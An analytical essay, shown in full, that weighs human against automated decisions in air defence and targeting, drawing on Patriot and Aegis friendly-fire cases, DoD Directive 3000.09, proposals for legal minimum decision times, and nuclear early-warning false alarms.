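Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system for ships. Both systems can identify tracks, pick out threats for an operator to engage, or fire on their own at anything that meets set criteria, but the Army and Navy used these functions differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help to identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. Navy training also stressed the sailors' responsibility and warned them that identification equipment can fail.

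Under the Navy's approach, the crew of the cruiser Vincennes made a far deadlier error on July 3, 1988, when they fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655 in the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them, although data from the ship's Aegis system showed that it was climbing. They decided to fire about four minutes after it appeared on radar. They had reason to expect an attack and to fear the consequences of not firing, because the ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the Stark, a year earlier.

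According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had also identified the aircraft as civilian. Ding claims only that the altitude data were accurate. If Aegis did identify the aircraft as civilian, the software might have held fire when the crew did not. But in automatic mode it would have applied criteria chosen by the same crew, and nobody knows which criteria they would have chosen.

Official investigators concluded that the crew had unconsciously fitted the evidence to the attack they expected. In a later reconstruction, which Ding describes, Navy captain Kristen Ann Dotterway partly blames the software. Aegis may have replaced the airliner's track number with one entered by another ship, without notifying the crew, and then given the old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. On this account, the crew erred by relying on the old number, because anyone who asked for an update under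 it would have received correct data for the Navy aircraft, which really was descending.

The comparison of the two services shows that relying on people does not prevent disasters, but it can't show which service made fewer errors. The Navy's supposed scepticism about its equipment is also poorly documented for the time of the shootdown. The training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years later, and may reflect what the Navy learned from the shootdown.

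Under the same manual, sailors must assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and it does not return the right IFF code. This rule favours firing, even though a person applies it. If friendly aircraft failed to return the code on 1 percent of 41,000 flights, sailors following the rule would label 410 friendly flights as enemies. An organization can therefore leave the decision to people and still get many false positives, depending on what it tells them to do when they are unsure.

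### Faults that the crews inherited

Ding looks for the causes of these accidents in the development of the software, years earlier. American military projects have typically followed a "waterfall" sequence, in which officials set the requirements first, contractors then design and build the system, and operators try it only near the end, when basic changes are expensive.

Aegis displays did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Sailors in combat had to work this out by comparing altitudes from different moments, in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier systems, had argued fiercely in the 1970s for displaying the rate, but lost. The Navy's tests did not reveal how hard this was under attack, because crews could often guess when and from which direction a test target would come. Government auditors described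 these weaknesses in a report released three weeks after the shootdown. They had finished their interviews more than three months before the shootdown, so hindsight had little influence on their findings.

Patriot's identification equipment had also performed poorly in training exercises before the war, and the Defense Science Board could not understand why nobody had fixed the problem. In the Dhahran case, specialists knew about the timing error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

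Ding argues that even experienced crews would have had too little time and information to overrule Patriot's classifications. In the model of Amin and colleagues, a second opinion adds little when it is based on the same clues as the first. Requiring approval from a Patriot operator who sees mainly the software's conclusions may therefore delay a shot without making it much more accurate. An independent source of information, such as a working IFF reply or a controller who knows where friendly aircraft are, would probably help more than a change of mode.

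Ding's evidence that the waterfall method causes accidents is weaker. He examines three accidents involving software developed this way and one success involving software that developers revised continually with its users. The success was a flight-planning program used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, where, as he acknowledges, an error would have had different consequences. If 95 percent of military software came from waterfall projects, about 95 percent of software accidents would too, even if the method made no difference. Researchers would have to compare accident rates between the two methods to show that waterfall causes more accidents.

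The accounts of Patriot overlap more than they conflict. Hawley blames the development process as well as the training. Ding draws on his work, as do Kahn and colleagues, so their agreement with him is not independent confirmation.

### Two later shootdowns

In December 2024, the USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser whose identification equipment was not working properly, shot down an F/A-18 from the American aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports the Navy's finding that a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment contributed. The rushed training fits Hawley's explanation, but the crew made the decision themselves instead of leaving it to an automatic mode.

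A missing reply is weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile when the identification equipment is faulty. Suppose, for illustration, that working equipment gets the right reply from 99 percent of friendly aircraft and never from an enemy. A missing reply is then 100 times as likely from an enemy as from a friend. If a fault makes the equipment lose half the replies, a missing reply is only about twice as likely from an enemy. With ten friendly aircraft in the area for every enemy, the chance that an aircraft that does not reply is hostile falls from 91 percent to about 17 percent. A crew that still treated every such aircraft as hostile would be wrong about five times in six. To avoid this, the crew needs to know that the equipment is failing and roughly how badly.

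On March 2, 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM, the US military command for the region, attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) and said the cause was under investigation.

Press reports soon suggested that a pilot was responsible, although the term "air defences" could imply a missile battery on the ground. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* relays a *Wall Street Journal* account in which a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot fired three missiles by mistake while Iranian drones were entering the country. According to AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, US officials had not publicly confirmed the details. Binnie's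 *Iran conflict 2026* reports that in June three Iranian pilots, who had an obvious interest in taking the credit, claimed on state television that their own raid had caused the confusion.

*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported on September 24 that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification, although specialists who had studied images believed that a missile from an F/A-18 had hit at least one of the three F-15Es. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury*, updated on October 5, lists the cause only as friendly fire.

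If a pilot fired, this was a human false positive and is weak evidence about automatic batteries. It may also have been one error rather than three, since a pilot who mistakes a formation for the enemy is likely to fire at all of it. A former US fighter pilot quoted by NDTV found the mistake perplexing. He said pilots on air-defence missions should first query an aircraft's transponder and, even without a reply, should not fire unless the aircraft shows hostile intent. It is unclear whether the F-15Es had their transponders on. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before, so the pilot may have been especially afraid of letting a real attacker through.

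### What an accident file leaves out

Even a complete investigation covers only the decisions that went wrong. Ding puts friendly fire at 25 percent of Patriot's engagements in 2003 and Hawley at 18 percent, apparently because Ding's count includes the F-16. Patriot shot down two aircraft in 41,000 friendly flights, a rate of 0.005 percent. The 18 percent is the share of shots that were wrong, and it would have been lower if Iraq had fired more missiles. Calculating a false-positive rate that commanders could apply to another war requires the number of friendly aircraft that Patriot tracked and correctly left alone. None of these accounts includes that number, though it must be below 41,000 because many flights would not have passed near a battery.

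A count of accidents can mislead without the number of friendly tracks judged. Suppose that automatic batteries shoot down three friendly aircraft in a campaign and human crews shoot down one. If the batteries judged 60,000 friendly tracks and the crews 10,000, the batteries were wrong half as often per track. A fair comparison would also require that both groups judged similar tracks.

Misses are even harder to count. If a crew holds fire and a missile gets through, the record may describe an enemy attack without noting that someone could have stopped it. Shootdown investigations therefore cover mostly false positives, and policies based on them will tend to make crews too reluctant to fire.

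The response to the F/A-18 shootdown may be an example. The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so the rule caused no deaths. Using the invented figures from earlier, another nine missiles would have killed about 25 people. The rule's apparent success owed a good deal to luck, but it was still in force in 2017.

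Investigators also can't observe what the crew would have done in the machine's place, or the machine in the crew's, because a battery handles each track only once, with one crew and in one mode. Automatic mode would probably have fired at the Tornado too, since it would have used the same classification. A crew in semi-automatic mode might have approved the shot that killed the F/A-18 pilot, because the Army had trained them to believe their screens, which showed a ballistic missile. Or one of them might have asked why no other radar had reported a launch.

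Investigators know how each case ended, which can affect how they judge the people involved. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, arguing that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and considers the reprimand unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Boards also have reasons to look at some people more closely than others. Ding notes that their members are typically military operators who want to avoid implicating senior procurement officials. The 153-page official report on the Vincennes refers to the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

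An army could fill part of the gap by replaying recorded radar tracks, where they survive. It could mix false missiles with real ones, show them to crews who don't know the outcomes, and run the same tracks through the software in automatic mode. Lincoln Laboratory tested ACAS X in a similar way. The recordings would have to include ordinary flights and real attacks as well as accidents, or the test would have the same bias as the investigations. The test would then measure both error rates for the crews and the software on the same cases, although crews in a classroom would not be afraid of being hit by a missile.

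## Military rules on which decisions a person must take

Commanders must decide who may fire long before anyone runs such a replay. In the United States, they start from Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapon systems.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the department revised it in January 2023. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous if a person selects the targets. Developers must design both kinds so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

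The rules are meant to minimize the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, according to a release from the Department of War (the Department of Defense's second name since 2025). This amounts to reducing the expected cost of false positives. It doesn't cover false negatives, such as letting a real missile through, because those are not unintended engagements.

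What the directive requires depends largely on the word "appropriate". Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, points out in a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each shot. It also doesn't specify where in the process human judgment belongs. An operator who approves every missile exercises judgment, and so, arguably, does a commander who switches a battery to automatic for the night. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the revised version for its ambiguous terms and for allowing some waivers of the senior reviews required before development and fielding. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Allies use wording that is no more precise, such as Britain's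 "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care", both quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army website.

The 2023 version may already be out of date. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The public text holds commanders accountable but sets no minimum level of human judgment. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline as early September. It is unclear whether the department met it. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That would make the phrase harder for a later administration to drop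 but would not by itself define it.

In April 2026 the military also changed its targeting doctrine, a separate document on how American forces choose what to hit. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the new text as envisioning "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Under current practice, a person initiates the actions. With such a system, a strike would go ahead if a distracted officer did nothing, like a plant shutdown that proceeds unless someone vetoes it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

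International law is unlikely to settle soon which military decisions a person must take. At a United Nations conference in Geneva in November 2026, nearly 100 countries pushed to adopt binding rules on autonomous weapons quickly, but countries including the United States, Israel and Russia opposed this. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that the conference agreed to work on proposals for two more years, which may end in optional rules.

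### Lives and targets on one scale

In *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, three US Air Force officers, DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), divide a targeting decision into four steps. A pilot hunting an anti-aircraft missile site, for example, has to list her options, list the possible results of each, estimate the probability of each result, and assign each result a value. The officers would give the first three steps mainly to machines, because people are poor at estimating probabilities and worse at combining them. They would reserve the fourth for commanders, because it requires valuing both a life and a military objective.

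Suppose the pilot can attack from close range, with an 80 percent chance of destroying the site and a 12 percent chance of dying, or from long range, with chances of 50 and 2 percent. Write *S* for the value of destroying the site and *P* for the loss of the pilot. The expected values are:

- close range: 0.80*S* − 0.12*P*
- long range: 0.50*S* − 0.02*P*

Close range is better when *S* is more than a third of *P*. She should go in close if the site would otherwise shoot down an average of 0.5 pilots, but stay back if the average would be 0.2. The machine can supply all four percentages, but choosing a range also requires somebody to state how much the site matters.

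DeWees and colleagues suggest that a commander obtain such values by assigning points. If sinking an enemy aircraft carrier adds 1,000 points and losing a fighter jet subtracts 500, then sinking one carrier without loss scores the same as sinking two and losing two fighters. A commander who strongly prefers one of these results should change the points, or the software will make choices she disagrees with. This check is useful, but the points will often fail it because military losses do not simply add up. Losing two fighters may be more acceptable to a commander who has 40 than to one who has only two, so commanders have to assign points to whole outcomes rather than to single aircraft.

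Commanders can enter these values in advance, which lets a machine act at its own speed. A person then still makes the value judgment without having to approve each shot.

### Fixing the balance at design

Santoro starts from a similar division but draws a stronger conclusion. His example is a report that links a threat to a white van, in a place where many white vans are harmless. Whether a person or a machine decides, it must trade missed threats against wrongful strikes. He argues that doctrine, rules of engagement and political accountability should settle that trade-off beforehand, because soldiers under fire will settle it inconsistently. He thinks the last-second override is least reliable when the stakes are highest, since time is short and the harm is irreversible.

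His case rests on three premises. First, if cues such as a van's route and timing are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. Second, the operator has no more information than the system. Third, if a situation is too strange for a model trained on extensive records, a single tired person is unlikely to handle it better. Operators would still watch for signs that the whole system was drifting or failing, but they would not second-guess individual shots.

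The example also shows how much an army can fix in advance. Suppose one white van in 500 in a district carries explosives, and soldiers see a van moving in a way that is 50 times as common among vans with explosives as among harmless ones. The chance that it is dangerous is about 9 percent. In a district where one van in 20 carries explosives, the same movement makes the chance 72 percent. If a wrongful strike counts twice as heavily as a missed threat, the threshold for firing is 67 percent, so soldiers should hold fire in the first district and shoot in the second. An army can set the 2-to-1 ratio years ahead, but it has to know the base rate in each place to set how much evidence is enough. Setting the amount of evidence without the base rate is roughly the mistake the Army made with the firing logic it adapted for Patriot.

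Design-time control also requires an organization that designs the system carefully and monitors it later. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten posts. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but Santoro's plan loses one of its two safeguards wherever nobody monitors a system after deployment.

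### The case for a legal minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, argued in April 2026 that Congress should set a minimum of human involvement in lethal engagements. Its main reason was that current AI fails differently from older weapons software. Engineers wrote the rules for older systems such as Patriot and Aegis and could trace an error afterwards. A machine-learning model derives its rules from examples, and in conditions unlike those examples it can give wrong answers with high confidence and no warning.

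The group's best evidence comes from Maven, the Pentagon's program for finding objects in drone and satellite images. Its early training data came largely from Afghanistan, so it was of little use for following refugees at the start of Russia's invasion of Ukraine until analysts added local images. Enemies can also cause such failures deliberately, by corrupting training data or altering what a sensor detects. In one demonstration, researchers put strips of tape on a stop sign, and an image-recognition system classified it as a speed limit sign.

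The proposed law would require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the delay if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt. Developers would also have to show, before a contract is awarded, how reliable their system is, and list its training data, known failures and unsuitable uses. Santoro could accept the requirements for developers, since they move control to the design stage.

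The five-second delay is harder to defend. The group cites research, including a laboratory study of drivers taking over from automated cars, as showing that people understand almost nothing of a situation in under three seconds and gain little more understanding after seven. But it also argues that an operator cannot process a recommendation and override it when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less. If so, five seconds would rarely allow an override. The group calls the delay necessary but not sufficient.

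The exemptions would probably exclude Patriot's defence against ballistic missiles from the law, including the case in which a battery in automatic mode fired on a false missile track. The law might also have little effect on small drones. According to Mother Jones, software takes control of many drones in Ukraine for the last 500 metres, or ten seconds of flight at 50 metres a second. If an operator had already chosen the target, the drone is semi-autonomous under the directive. If jamming has cut the link and the software picks a new target, no operator can use the five seconds. The group concedes that broken communications are the strongest argument for autonomy, but adds that they also prevent anyone from stopping a mistake.

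### What evidence would decide it

Both sides agree that hurried operators tend to approve whatever the machine proposes. They disagree about what follows when the machine is out of its depth. Santoro asks why a person would do better than the model there, but an operator who can only block shots does not have to be better than the model. The operator only has to prevent more harm by blocking wrong shots than they cause by blocking right ones. These invented figures are for 100 shots that software proposes:

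| | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong shots proposed | 2 | 40 |
| Share of wrong shots the operator blocks | 50% | 20% |
| Wrong shots blocked | 1 | 8 |
| Right shots blocked (3% of them) | 2.9 | 1.8 |

In familiar conditions, even a fairly alert operator does more harm than good unless a wrongful strike is at least 2.9 times as bad as a missed threat. In unfamiliar conditions, a much poorer operator is worth having even if a wrongful strike is only a quarter as bad as a missed threat. On these numbers, both the novelty argument and the case for requiring approval everywhere fail. The table leaves out the delay from seeking approval, which would count against approval in both columns.

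Neither side offers real values for these rows. The replay test for air-defence crews could supply them if it included recordings from a region absent from the software's training data, some deliberately deceptive inputs, and decision times from five seconds to a minute. If operators blocked hardly any wrong shots in the unfamiliar recordings, Santoro would be right about overrides. If they blocked many more wrong shots than right ones once they had about ten seconds, a legal minimum decision time would be justified, though it should probably be longer than five seconds.

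An operator must also be able to use the time. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, who compared Patriot with Aegis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommend making AI decision aids safer through user training, consistent interface design and organizational procedures that match what the system can do. Americans for Responsible Innovation, citing research by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, adds that the operator must understand roughly how the system picks targets, know the situation and be able to question the system's output. An operator who sees only a label and a button meets none of these conditions, even with a long delay.

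Conditions vary by type of combat as well as by region. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, accepts that autonomous weapons may work in open sky or at sea but not in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 and authorized fire on the wrong location, wounding two Rangers. Radio intercepts, the snipers' reports and the machine-gun team had all supported that decision. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped, but Ramos would still leave the decision to a person. The incident only weakly supports leaving it to a person, since a person made this mistake with more information than most soldiers have. The snipers and gunners may also have been looking at the same movement, in which case the same evidence was counted twice.

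Ramos suggests having the machine check the person, the reverse of the usual arrangement. After a strike near an Iranian naval base hit a school and killed an estimated 120 children, targeting experts made a similar proposal, telling Bloomberg that software could compare each target with public maps and refer any discrepancy to a person. Because such a check can only flag strikes, not start them, it adds no wrongly identified targets, and it can run while people prepare the attack.

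### Losses that may not be tradable

DeWees and colleagues acknowledge that ethical theories differ on whether anyone should trade lives against objectives. If a carrier is worth 1,000 points and a bystander's life 10, software that compares the totals would approve an attack that is certain to kill 99 bystanders. If a bystander's death counted as an infinite loss, the software would never attack, because nearly every attack carries some chance of killing a bystander, and even a tiny chance of an infinite loss makes the expected loss infinite. A limit such as "no attack with more than a 5 percent chance of killing a civilian" does work, but choosing 5 percent over 4 still trades lives against objectives.

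Supporters of explicit values can answer that a commander who orders an attack has already weighed these things, and that writing the numbers down exposes them to criticism. She has weighed them for that attack, but judging one target worth the risk is far from accepting a fixed exchange rate for every attack that software will make in her name. The International Committee of the Red Cross would limit the problem by banning the use of autonomous weapons against people and restricting them to military objectives, though people may be inside or near those too.

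The law of armed conflict also makes it difficult to fix values in advance. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. It also requires attackers to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. A bridge may have great military value while an enemy column approaches it and very little an hour after the column has crossed, so a value set when the system was designed would be out of date. Santoro replies that doctrine and the law already balance risks in advance. They do set limits, but a commander still judges each attack within them. Letting commanders adjust the values, as DeWees and colleagues want, fits the law better than a fixed balance. But the closer to the attack they adjust them, the more their decisions resemble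 the hurried judgment that Santoro distrusts.

When several people are involved, it can also happen that none of them is held responsible. Military justice already distinguishes between honest mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing, and Santoro would extend these distinctions to the engineers, buyers and senior officers behind a system. An engineer who ignored a known failure would answer for more than one who followed sound procedures. This covers systems that someone built or bought badly, but a system that works as intended can also cause harm. With the threshold for the white van at 67 percent, one in three of the strikes that only just qualify will hit a harmless van, even if every probability is right, nobody is careless and no operator misreads anything. The person who chose the 2-to-1 ratio accepted those deaths in advance, which is a good reason to keep that person's name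 on record, as DeWees and colleagues propose, though it is less clear what a court martial could charge them with.

### Nuclear launch

On September 26, 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites signaled that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm because ground radar showed nothing and he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on clouds as rocket flames.

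Petrov knew what an attack would probably look like, which the satellites did not measure. His judgment is therefore a good example of a second opinion that overlaps little with the first, but one case can't establish an error rate for people. Suppose a serious false alarm comes once a decade and officers believe one in ten of them. The chance of getting through 50 years without a mistaken report is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. If they believe only one in a hundred, the chance rises to 95 percent, but the remaining 5 percent is still a very high risk when a mistaken report could lead to nuclear war.

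Expected cost is little help in deciding whether a machine should make the launch decision. If a mistaken launch would kill 100 million people and the machine launched in one of every million false alarms, the expected loss would be 100 lives per false alarm. At one in a thousand, it would be 100,000. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 false alarms without a mistaken launch, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million, far more than anyone will ever observe. Simulations can add cases, but only of kinds that somebody has thought of, and few engineers would have anticipated the sunlight on clouds that caused the Soviet false alarm of 1983. If the loss is unlimited, any chance of it makes the expected cost infinite, so expected cost cannot rank two options that both carry some chance of it.

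Minimax regret doesn't require probabilities, but someone must still estimate the size of each loss. If launching on a false alarm and failing to answer a real attack would both be unlimited losses, both options have unlimited regret, so the rule can't choose between them. If the losses are given finite values, the choice depends on which of two unimaginable losses someone assigned the smaller value. Cumulative regret doesn't suit this decision either, because a system can't learn from its early errors if the first one leaves no later decisions to improve.

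The irreversibility of a launch is a firmer reason for caution than either calculation. A country whose missile submarines would survive a first strike can wait and still retaliate, so it loses only what an earlier launch would have achieved. But no one can recall a missile fired at a false alarm. This is a reason against automatic launch even if the machine is more accurate than the officer, and equally against letting a person launch on a warning alone.

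In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty, has no means of verification and does not bind Russia. It also does not specify how much time the person must have to decide or where the warning of an attack may come from. A president with a few minutes to decide and a screen showing incoming missiles would be in much the same position as the Patriot crews. Human control would then depend heavily on whether the president could check the warning against a second, independent sensor.
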